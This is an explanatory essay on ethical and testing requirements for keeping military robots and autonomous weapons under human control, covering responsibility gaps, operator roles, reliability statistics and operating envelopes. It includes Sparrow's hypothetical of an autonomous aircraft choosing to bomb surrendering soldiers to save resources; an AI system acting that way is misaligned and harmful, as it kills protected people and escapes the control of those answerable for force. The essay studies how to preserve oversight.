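# Ethical requirements for building and testing military robots that must stay under human control

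## What does it mean for a military robot to stay under human control?

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or acts in them on behalf of an armed force. This definition includes a bomb-disposal vehicle that a soldier steers by remote control, even though the vehicle does almost nothing on its own. It also includes an armed drone that a pilot flies from a distant base. The human operator of such a drone may make every decision about targets and force (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, covers swarms, weapons that act alone throughout an engagement, and software that guides a weapon over the last stretch to its target, for instance after the radio link has failed. It also covers programs that sift sensor data and nominate targets for people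 to attack. These programs are not robots, but people who rely on them face many of the same problems.

Armed forces and governments say that people will control these machines and answer for what they do. The law of war already takes this for granted. It obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for an American think tank, add that machines are not moral agents: if someone commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, the crime is that person's and the weapon is the tool. Control therefore matters for two reasons. Someone has to be able to steer the use of force, and someone has to have known and decided enough to answer for it fairly afterwards. (Philosophers have turned these concerns into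 two conditions, tracking and tracing.)

### Autonomy belongs to functions

An operator directs or supervises a robot during a mission. A commander decides to send the robot on the mission and sets its purpose and limits. Military doctrine makes a similar distinction between command and control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites the Australian doctrine, in which command carries responsibility, authority and accountability, while control is a narrower authority over part of what other units do. In the debate about robots, "human control" has a broader meaning that covers the decisions of both commanders and operators.

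An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further action by a person. This definition follows the directive that governs American practice, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The definition covers machines of any shape, including some that don't use artificial intelligence. Because the weapon selects its own targets, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when.

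Besides these two functions, a robot also drives, avoids obstacles, searches, classifies and tracks what it finds, and aims. A person or the software may control each of these functions, or they may share control. Hepworth and colleagues therefore describe autonomy as a spectrum across movement, sensing, identification and engagement. Calling a whole machine autonomous doesn't specify which of its functions are autonomous.

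The US Department of Defense directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the target. The weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and home in. Picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as selecting a target, but telling the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model does not, because a type of target is not a specific group. Two machines with almost the same software can therefore be classed differently, and so can two modes of the same machine.

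The functions can also be spread across several machines, so judging how autonomous a gun is may require examining the drone above it. Horowitz and Scharre count the munition, launcher, sensors, targeting process and communications links as parts of a single weapon system, even when they are on different platforms. Government experts at the United Nations took a similar view in September 2026. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), their description covers one weapon, or several working together, that identify, select and attack a target without human intervention.

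### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Suppose an armed ground robot has tracks, cameras, a thermal imager and a machine gun. It drives itself along a route while its software searches the images for armed people and military vehicles. When the software finds a match, the robot stops, aims and sends a picture with the possible target outlined and labelled to an operator two kilometres away. If the operator approves the attack, the robot fires. If the operator refuses, it resumes its search. The operator can also abort an attack that is already under way. A commander has set the area, the hours and the kinds of target in advance. Under the American definitions, this robot is a semi-autonomous weapon.

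People usually classify such machines by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", a person approves each action. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", a person sets limits beforehand and the machine works within them. The ground robot as described has a human in the loop. If its makers changed one setting so that it fired after ten seconds unless the operator refused, the operator would be on the loop. If they took away the operator's screen, only the commander's limits would remain, and the human would be out of the loop.

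These labels matter in policy. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text describes an expected shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI does so "with human monitoring". Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions.

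Having an operator in the loop tells us little about control. Suppose a ground robot sends its operator a proposal every twenty seconds, each with a cropped picture and nothing to check it against. The operator is in the loop but decides almost nothing. United Nations negotiators had this sort of case in mind in July 2024, when they extended their draft description of autonomous weapons to those that need "only nominal human input after activation". The campaign group Article 36 supported the extension in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), as a guard against loopholes.

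Haste and dependence on machines may not be enough to destroy control, however. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds to act, knows the target only through sensors and processors, and relies on computers to guide the missile. In their view, the pilot still has meaningful control. If they are right, the pilot must differ from the hurried robot operator in some other way, presumably in what each knows about the weapon and the situation and in how far each can rely on the information the machines provide.

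The third position is also hard to judge by its label. A ship's crew may set a gun to shoot down incoming missiles over an empty stretch of sea, for one hour, in one direction. No one approves the individual shots, yet the crew may well have more control over what the gun hits than the robot's operator has in a crowded street. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that one can seldom tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on use usually matter more.

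### Three phrases for human control

The best-known phrase for what the labels miss is meaningful human control. Article 36 first used it in 2013, in a report on British policy. Its exact content is still in dispute, but the core is control good enough that a person can steer the use of force and fairly answer for it. Horowitz and Scharre, who compared the statements of its advocates with the way soldiers use existing weapons, found three components:

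- operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons;
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training.

The *Statement on Box V* (2026) by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots likewise treats users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of human control.

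A military robot can be highly autonomous and still be under meaningful human control, as long as some person can direct its use of force and be held accountable for it. How strict this requirement is depends on how one understands its purpose. On one view, it is a design principle that helps people comply with the existing law of war. On the other, which Horowitz and Scharre call maximalist, it is an additional standard, and a weapon that failed to meet it would be unlawful even if soldiers could use it in compliance with every other rule.

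Hepworth and colleagues object that the phrase assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They argue that as the robots become more capable, the human role shifts from control to command, and the standard should shift too. This objection is somewhat persuasive against requiring a person to approve every shot, but much less so against the three components above, which a commander could satisfy by setting good limits on a well-understood weapon.

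American policy uses a different phrase, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The think tank CNAS (2023) observed that the revised directive kept this wording and called it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The directive permits a weapon to select and attack targets alone, provided that its design leaves people as much judgement as the department considers appropriate. It does not specify how much that is, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the revision again left the term without clarification. The vagueness is useful because a missile-defence gun and a ground robot in a town require different levels of human judgement, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to establish that any given weapon fails to meet the requirement.

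The expert group at the United Nations has moved from "meaningful human control" to a third phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to ThePrint, the phrase is meant to ensure that systems which identify, select and engage targets without human intervention comply with the law of war. It allows the form of control to vary with the situation. The questions states had to consider in 2025 included whether it also allows control to end before the weapon has chosen a target, and which features of the context should determine how much control is necessary and when, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The phrase is part of a negotiation that has two more years to run, and the legal force of the result is undecided, as News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

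Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) uses the first and third phrases side by side and treats the substance as more important than the term. That seems sensible, but the substance is the difficult part. Suppose the ground robot loses its radio link, and the commander has authorised it to keep attacking whatever matches its target list inside the fixed area. The American phrase allows this if the department finds the commander's earlier judgement sufficient. The United Nations phrase allows it in some contexts, which have not yet been specified. Under meaningful human control, whether it is allowed depends on how well the commander could foresee what the robot would attack. An engineer could not work out from any of the three phrases when to make the robot stop.

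### Requirements and tests

Engineers use "requirement" narrowly, to mean a statement that someone can show to be true or false of a system. "The operator shall remain in control" is not a requirement in this sense, but "When the operator presses abort, the gun stops firing within half a second" becomes one once its author adds the conditions, such as the distance and the quality of the radio link. The American directive instructs officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements", though its glossary does not define the term.

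Verification means checking whether the makers built what the specification describes, and validation means checking whether the robot does what people need from it in actual use. Test and evaluation supports both by producing evidence about how the robot behaves and judging that evidence against stated criteria. Developmental testing takes place while the designers can still change the design. Operational testing is done in conditions close to real missions, ideally with the kind of people who will use the robot.

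A robot can pass a test of its abort button and still fail a test of whether an operator can use the button in time. Suppose testers press the button ten thousand times and the gun always stops within half a second. They have verified the requirement. They then test the robot with an operator who has a second radio to listen to and a tired crew around. The robot proposes a man carrying a tripod as a target, and the operator approves. The operator looks again and needs three seconds to see the mistake, but the burst lasts two seconds, so it is over before the operator can press the button.

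A quicker operator, or one more wary of tripods, might have refused the proposal at once. With the same robot, a person would then have controlled the use of force, which no one did in this case. Control therefore depends on the robot and the operator together, within the limits the commander has set, and testing the robot alone cannot establish it.

Most tests nevertheless examine the robot. The American directive's definition of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between human and machine, but its section on testing covers hardware, software, cyber attack, the robustness of the AI, the speed of reprogramming and the survival of safety features after an update. That section does not mention operators, although the realistic operational testing it calls for could include them. A separate provision requires the military services to certify that operators have been trained,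 which is evidence about the person. Officials must confirm before fielding that the interfaces and the training "have been demonstrated" to allow human judgement, but only for autonomous weapons that need senior approval. The armed ground robot is semi-autonomous and needs no such approval. Its makers could show that the abort button works, and an instructor could certify the operator, without anyone watching that operator deal with one of the robot's mistakes.

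## What must be true for a person to be responsible for what the robot does?

People are ordinarily responsible for an outcome if they had control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Suppose a robot mistakes a surveyor's tripod for a weapon and kills the surveyor after an operator approves the attack. Several people each had a little control and a little knowledge. The operator approved the attack but relied on a picture and a label that the robot supplied. The commander chose the street and the hour and knew that the software makes mistakes, but not which ones. The programmers may have known that it confuses long, thin objects with weapons, but they had no say in where the army would use it.

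If nobody had enough control and knowledge, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that we cannot fairly hold anybody responsible for the death. This is so even though the operator pressed the button, just as we don't blame a driver for causing a crash when someone has secretly cut the brakes.

### Sparrow's argument for a gap

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Its artificial intelligence chose to attack, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. No sensor failed and nobody gave a bad order. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but it is unclear whom to charge when the aircraft made the decision.

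The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle anyway. A machine that learns from experience will also do things its programmers could not predict or control, and Sparrow compares them to parents, who are no longer responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

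The armed forces prefer to hold the commander responsible, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are only somewhat unpredictable. He thinks it no longer holds once a weapon really chooses its targets, because the commander's orders then influence what the weapon does but don't determine it.

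The only candidate left is the machine, and to hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it. On Sparrow's view, a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. Such a machine would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. He expects robots to remain like child soldiers for the foreseeable future, too independent for their commanders to control fully but unable to be held responsible for what they do.

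The gap matters to Sparrow because he thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. He sees this as the least respect we owe an enemy, and thinks nobody could enforce the rules of war without it. He accepts that an occasional accident is nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He thinks using them is unfair either to the people they may kill or, if an officer is blamed anyway, to that officer.

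Sparrow concedes that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem of responsibility for a while, but that a version of it returns when that person depends on a machine's output. His example is a fighter pilot whose computer labels the aircraft on the screen as friend or foe. He leaves open whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if the labels were wrong. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, were confident that a pilot in much the same position has meaningful control.

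### Can the commander answer for an accepted risk?

The most natural reason to hold a commander responsible is that the commander knew the weapon might go wrong and used it anyway. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two versions of this argument in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. According to Susanne Burri, a conscientious commander deploys an autonomous weapon only if they can identify conditions that make its use of lethal force permissible, and is responsible for the harm if those conditions don't hold. Johannes Himmelreich defines the control that a commander needs. In all relevantly similar situations, the outcome must occur if the commander gives a particular order and not occur otherwise. The outcome may be a probability, such as a one in a thousand chance of hitting a civilian.

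Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the commander must then be confident that the battlefield resembles the one they pictured. That confidence is rarely justified in a cluttered place where enemies, civilians and other machines keep moving.

This seems right, but it changes Sparrow's problem. An artillery officer can find out how widely shells scatter at a given range and whether a school lies within that area. A commander who knew as much about the ground robot's errors, including what causes them and how often they happen in streets like this one, would be in nearly the same moral position. Sparrow's argument works only if the robot's "choice" is more than behaviour that people can't fully predict, and he admits that what more it involves remains rather mysterious. (*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects his argument altogether and finds nothing morally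 problematic in principle about autonomous weapons.) For the robots that armies can buy, the responsibility gap looks mostly like a lack of knowledge, which testing can reduce.

But this reply makes the commander responsible only for taking the risk, not for a deliberate killing. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that international criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, so a commander surprised by a robot's bizarre error of perception could escape conviction. They also reject the proposal that the state should simply pay for the damage regardless of fault. Compensation repairs a loss, but it can't replace a criminal trial, which condemns a person's act.

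Another reply is that it is a mistake to look for one culprit. Some philosophers, including Seumas Miller, appeal to collective responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already solves the problem by distributing responsibility among many people. This is a fair description of how armies work, and it keeps an inquiry from stopping at whoever operated the weapon. But dividing responsibility among many people doesn't guarantee that together they are fully responsible for what the robot does. The engineers may truthfully say that nobody could test every situation, the reviewers that they relied on the engineers, and the commander that the reviewers had approved the weapon.

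### Tracking: does the robot respond to the right reasons?

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to say what would close the gap. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to go out and help someone in the street but still stay indoors, because his mechanism doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashing victim's mechanism may respond to reasons, but it isn't really the victim's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the robot as part of the mechanism through which soldiers and engineers act, which leads them to two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

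Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to respond differently when those reasons differ. The system would register children at the target if, and only if, they were there. If the facts or the orders changed so that the commander had reason to call off the attack, the system would change its behaviour accordingly.

They illustrate the condition with a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. Most of the wolves stood in snow, and the program was looking at the snow. A husky in the snow would have counted as a wolf. So a high score on a set of pictures does not establish tracking, and an engineer who wants to claim it for the ground robot has more to show:

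- whose reasons the robot is supposed to follow, and which ones, since the condition itself leaves this open;
- which visible features stand for those reasons (for "do not attack people who surrender", these might be raised hands or a dropped rifle);
- that the robot's behaviour changes when these features change, and stays the same when only the snow, the light or the colour of a wall does;
- that it does so often enough, by a threshold that somebody has set for the purpose in hand.

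Another way to meet the condition is to make the situation easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that can't cope with cyclists. An army could similarly keep a robot that can't recognise surveyors out of towns. The engineer then has to show that the robot stays where it should, and the commander has to know that no surveyors are there.

Tracking doesn't make a robot's behaviour good. If a commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is tracking that commander's reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that it is under meaningful human control. A theory of responsibility should give this result, because the commander is plainly guilty. But an engineer who has established control still has to show separately that the robot can be used lawfully.

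### Tracing: does anyone understand it well enough?

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may justly blame them for those effects.

The responsible person need not be present when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this reasoning to airline pilots, who normally let the collision-avoidance system steer in a split-second emergency. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. If the pilot did so and the fault lay in the design, the designers are responsible. Designers must therefore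 make such checks possible without undue difficulty.

The same person must meet both parts of the condition. Suppose the programmers know exactly how the ground robot fails, but consider its use the army's responsibility. The commander accepts full responsibility for its use, but has been poorly trained and thinks the robot is better than it is. Everyone has acted in good faith, but no one has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so there is still a gap. This is a serious difficulty for Schulzke's solution. It is also a serious difficulty for Roorda's view that NATO's targeting procedures are enough to keep autonomous weapons under control, because commanders who follow those procedures exactly may still misjudge the machine.

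Tracing requires engineers to have evidence that a commander with the usual training can foresee what the robot will do, especially where it goes wrong. A written warning in a manual isn't sufficient. Engineers could show commanders a series of scenes, ask them what the robot will attack, and compare their answers with what it does. If even well-trained commanders guess badly, the robot is too hard to understand for its intended use, however accurate it is. No test of the robot can establish whether commanders also realise that they will have to answer for the result, because that depends on them and their institution.

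The phrase "in a position to understand" is somewhat vague, as an army could say it of anyone with access to the manual. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to remove another ambiguity from the framework so that designers can use it more easily.

### Three jobs for the human

In principle, tracking and tracing don't require an operator. Amoroso and Tamburrini are stricter. They derive three roles for people from the law of war, criminal law and human dignity, and hold that any acceptable arrangement must preserve all three.

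The person's first role is to act as a fail-safe, preventing a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. The reason given is that machines make different mistakes from people. In adversarial tests, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would catch at a glance. But a person can only catch what they can see. The engineer must therefore show that operators notice and stop the mistakes this particular robot makes, using the information it gives them, and not just that they are good at recognising objects.

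A person must also be an "accountability attractor", someone a court could convict if the weapon breaks the law. The engineer must therefore show that the operator gets enough information about what the robot has detected, and why it proposes an attack, to know what they are approving. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for both kinds of information, and for training in the weapon's likely failures. The court would also need a reliable record of what the operator saw, since otherwise it would have to guess what the operator knew.

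Lastly, a person must be the moral agent who decides that someone is to die. Burri argues that this is unnecessary, because a robot that attacks an enemy combatant shows them no disrespect, just as a lion shows none to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier may spare an enemy whom the law allows them to kill. If they are right, no improvement in accuracy could make up for the absence of a person, and the engineer would have to show that the operator has a real opportunity to decide against a lawful attack. This requirement rests on a more controversial premise than the other two, and it is hard to see how to measure whether a robot meets it.

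The three roles lead to a scale of five levels. At level one, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level two, the program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. Levels three, four and five are the familiar categories of human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level one or two by default and let states agree on exceptions. Level four might be acceptable for guns that only shoot down incoming missiles. They rule out level five unless the area and time are so limited that the targeting decisions still clearly belong to people. The ground robot is at level three. They would allow that level to be used against people only where there are no civilians, such as in deserts or on the high seas. So the robot could not patrol the surveyor's street, even though an operator approves every shot.

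### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas here the person takes the blame and partly protects the system and its makers. Douer and Meyer (2018) note in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* that designers often keep people in the loop to handle unexpected events, even though these people may have no means of handling them.

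Nominal control is worse for the operator than no control. One version of the ground robot might attack by itself, while another needs approval from the hurried operator described earlier, who approves every proposal without being able to check it. The surveyor is equally likely to die in both cases. If the first robot kills him, the investigators have to look at the commander, the makers and the officials who passed it. If the second does, they also have the name of the operator who approved the attack, and can easily stop there. That operator may face prosecution and years of self-reproach for a death they had no real chance of preventing.

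It would be unfair to blame an operator who catches one mistake in fifty for the other forty-nine. Other people may disagree, because even nominal control is rarely useless, and catching that one mistake does somebody a great service. But according to *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in AI systems, a person in the right causal position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it, which an operator with only nominal control lacks.

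There is some evidence that people are quick to blame the human. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI that instructed a person to make money, in one version by hacking bank accounts. They judged the person who carried this out more causal and more blameworthy. This only partly supports Elish's idea, since someone who knowingly robs a bank deserves the blame whoever suggested it. An operator misled by a bad picture is in a different position, and we can't tell from this experiment how people would judge that operator.

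### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer propose a number that testers might use to find out whether an operator's control is only nominal. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely.

Let Z be the final action, attack or hold. In the full definition, one takes the uncertainty about Z that remains when one knows everything the automation has sensed, inferred and selected, and divides it by the total uncertainty about Z. If the robot makes a recommendation Y and the operator has the last word, this reduces to:

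Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The operator's share ranges from 0, when the recommendation determines the action, to 1, when the action is independent of the recommendation. Suppose the robot recommends an attack half the time. If the operator always follows the recommendation, knowing the recommendation (Y) leaves no uncertainty about the action (Z), and the operator's share is 0. If the operator departs from the recommendation at random in 10% of cases, the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits. Attacks still make up half of all actions, so the total uncertainty about the action, H(Z), is 1 bit and the operator's share is about 0.47.

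Now add that the robot is wrong in 10% of cases, equally often in both directions:

| What the operator does | Share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the robot | 0 | 90% |
| Departs at random in 10% of cases | 0.47 | 82% |
| Departs exactly when the robot is wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% |

The careless operator in the second row and the perfect one in the third have the same share, and the coin-tosser has a higher share than either. The share measures how independent the operator is of the robot, but not whether that independence does any good. It is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to decide who should answer for one particular death. An operator who examines every proposal carefully and agrees each time, because the robot happens to be right, gets 0 despite having been able to refuse. A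 share of 0 is more worrying when the robot made mistakes during the trial, because it means the operator either approved every mistake or reversed every proposal.

A low share of responsibility may even be sensible. In Douer and Meyer's calculations, a rational operator's share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other things. The model ignores time, so it gives an operator in the loop the same share as one on the loop. It also assumes that the behaviour of operator and machine is stable, which is doubtful if the operator is learning or getting tired.

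Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on 60 people who used an automatic classifier to help them spot defective items by length. Those who were poor at the task but had an accurate classifier should have relied on it heavily, leaving them with a 12% share of the responsibility. Their actual share was 46%. They distinguished good items from bad less well than the classifier did alone, so they would have done better to follow it. This was a simple laboratory task with no lives at stake, but it shows that people can influence an outcome much more than their judgement warrants.

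Testers therefore need to know how the results change when the operator doesn't follow the robot. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) takes a step toward this by scoring how blameworthy an action is relative to an alternative, with a discount that depends on the cost of the decisions. If the alternative is to follow the robot, the operator who departs from it at random makes eight more wrong decisions in every hundred, while the one who catches its mistakes makes ten fewer.

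## What must be established about the robot's own behaviour?

The calculations of the operator's share assumed that the robot is wrong in 10% of cases. For a real robot, someone has to establish how often it goes wrong, in which situations, and whether these findings will still hold a month later. An operator can't work this out during a mission, and a commander who doesn't know it can't meet the tracing condition.

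### A bounded operating envelope

The operating envelope is the stated range of tasks, places, times, targets and conditions within which testers have established how the robot behaves. For the armed ground robot, it might be daylight patrols of up to four hours on paved roads, against military vehicles, in areas that civilians have left.

Without an envelope, testers can't say which conditions their trials represent, and a commander can't tell whether a planned mission resembles anything they tested. There is also a legal reason to set one. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. A person can do this only if strict limits keep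 the number of possible outcomes small. Armed forces mostly observe such limits today, typically using these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a supervisor who can intervene.

Showing that an envelope is the right one is much harder than writing it down. Testers have to try the robot close to each boundary, where its behaviour may start to change. They also have to show that a commander can tell whether a mission falls inside the envelope. A commander can check for daylight with a clock, but checking for civilians is harder. Makers of driverless cars call this kind of envelope an operational design domain, and *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes how to validate such domains as an open research question.

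### Reliability inside the envelope

Reliability is how often the robot does what it is supposed to do. If reliability is low, the operator has to catch many mistakes and will miss some. The operator also can't decide how far to rely on the robot without knowing how reliable it is.

According to the ICRC, the target profile (the pattern of sensor readings that counts as a target) must fit only lawful targets, the sensors must detect that pattern, the software must match it correctly, and the shot must hit. If each of these four steps independently succeeds in 99% of cases, all four succeed in only about 96%.

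A single success rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of fault, so Larwood and colleagues give testers a separate question for each. Accuracy is the probability of an acceptable response to a typical input, and bias is a persistent pattern in the unacceptable responses. Variability is how much the response changes when the input stays the same. Instability is a large change in the output after a small change in the input, as when a warning light switches between red and green because a reading hovers around 50%. A robot with a good average may still outline a tripod as a weapon in one video frame and not in the next, and its operator has three seconds to make sense of this.

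*Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, says that how reliable a system must be depends on its operating domain, and that combat may demand a much higher standard than training. An AI system that replaces people or older equipment must perform at least as reliably as they did.

The same error rates produce a higher proportion of wrong proposals where fewer of the people present are armed. Suppose the robot flags 99% of the armed people it sees and 1% of the unarmed ones. In a trench where half the people are armed, one proposal in a hundred is wrong. In a street with ten armed people among a thousand, the robot flags about ten armed people and ten unarmed ones, so half its proposals are wrong.

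### How many trials does it take?

Suppose testers show the robot n unarmed people, one at a time, and it never proposes an attack. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers can exclude a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence when

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to exclude | Trials needed, with no failures |
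|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence is roughly three divided by that rate. "95% confidence" means that a robot with that failure rate or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials, or 473 if the testers decide in advance to allow one failure. A robot that fails once in a thousand encounters is well below that rate, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials.

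Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how many people the robot meets. If it passes 200 unarmed people a day, it will propose to attack two of them every day.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers make 300 trials out of 30 recordings by playing each one ten times. If the software always responds to a recording in the same way, they really have 30 trials, which exclude only failure rates above about 9.5%. And if they want to exclude a rate of 1% separately for three kinds of light, four distances and five kinds of clothing, they need 60 × 299, or 17,940 trials. They could manage with fewer if they showed that some of these conditions make no difference, but that requires evidence too. (Testing the robot together with its operators also takes a sample of operators.)

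### Why a clean record may not hold in war

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations the robot will meet. Suppose the robot fails once in a thousand encounters in dry weather and once in twenty in the rain. Testers who worked only on dry days may honestly report a failure rate below 1%. If a third of the encounters in war happen in the rain, the true rate is about 1.7%. The testers can correct this by also testing in the rain, but only if they recognise that rain might affect the robot.

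An enemy is a worse problem because it chooses the situations the robot faces. Suppose a certain painted pattern makes the robot mistake a tank for a delivery van. Random trials would almost never include that pattern, but an enemy who discovered it could paint it on every tank and cause the failure every time. The enemy can also jam the radio link, as both sides do in Ukraine. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, decoys and unforeseen interactions with other weapons, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

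Testers can hire a skilled team to look for ways to fool the robot. If the team finds none in a month, that shows how hard the robot is to fool for people with the same skill, equipment and time, but it doesn't give testers a failure rate.

### Predictability of effects

A robot is predictable if a person can foresee what it will do, and understandable if a person can grasp why it does it. Neither is the same as reliability. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood gives the example of missiles that home in on the strongest source of radio waves in view. These missiles can't tell military sources from civilian ones, so a missile fired where both are present may well hit the wrong target, and anyone who knows the missile could foresee this. Wood also points out that combat dogs may be highly reliable even though they are opaque. Predictability and understandability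 also differ from each other, since everyone understands how a die works but nobody can predict the next throw.

A commander directs force by choosing where and when to send the robot. If they can't foresee what it will attack there, the choice gives them little control over the result. The ICRC made a similar point in 2018, when it asked for a sufficiently close connection between the intention of the person who activates the weapon and the consequences of the attack. This requires both the weapon and its interaction with its surroundings to be predictable.

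To show that the robot is predictable, testers can repeat the same scene and see how much its behaviour varies. They can then extend the commanders' forecasting test from single scenes to whole missions, with commanders also forecasting where and when the robot will attack. A robot that is right 99% of the time may do badly in this test if commanders can't recognise a pattern in its mistakes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, also want designers and testers to ensure that weapons are understandable, though they admit that this is difficult for systems that learn. They treat learning, swarming and long searches for targets as strong reasons to leave more of the decision to a person, since all three can make a weapon less predictable. An explanation can also help a commander predict the robot's behaviour. Anyone who knew that the program for telling wolves from huskies relied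 on snow could have predicted that it would mistake huskies in snow for wolves.

### Recognisable limits

The robot should detect that it has left its envelope, or at least make this visible to the operator. Otherwise the operator will keep relying on test results that no longer apply. A robot can easily detect some limits, such as the end of its permitted hours, but not others. For example, a robot trained to distinguish soldiers from civilians may label a firefighter in breathing apparatus as one or the other with high confidence, without indicating that its training included no similar examples.

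Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the system reaches the edge of its domain, but add that this moment may be difficult to detect. As an alternative, they propose a safety margin, designing the system for a wider range of conditions than it is expected to meet. They also propose that testers check whether performance declines gradually or collapses beyond the edge. Some learning programs work like a lookup table and can't respond to inputs that were absent from their training.

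Testers gather this evidence by taking the robot outside its operating envelope in as many ways as they can think of, and recording how often and how quickly it gives a warning. They should also count false alarms inside the envelope, because an operator who hears ten an hour will soon ignore the real one.

### Behaviour when something fails

When the radio link fails, the operator can no longer intervene. The commander must know in advance what the robot will do then, because any remaining control depends on it. A ground robot could stop and make its gun safe, drive back the way it came, or carry on within the commander's limits. None of these is safe everywhere. A robot that stops may block the road for an ambulance, and an aircraft can't stop at all.

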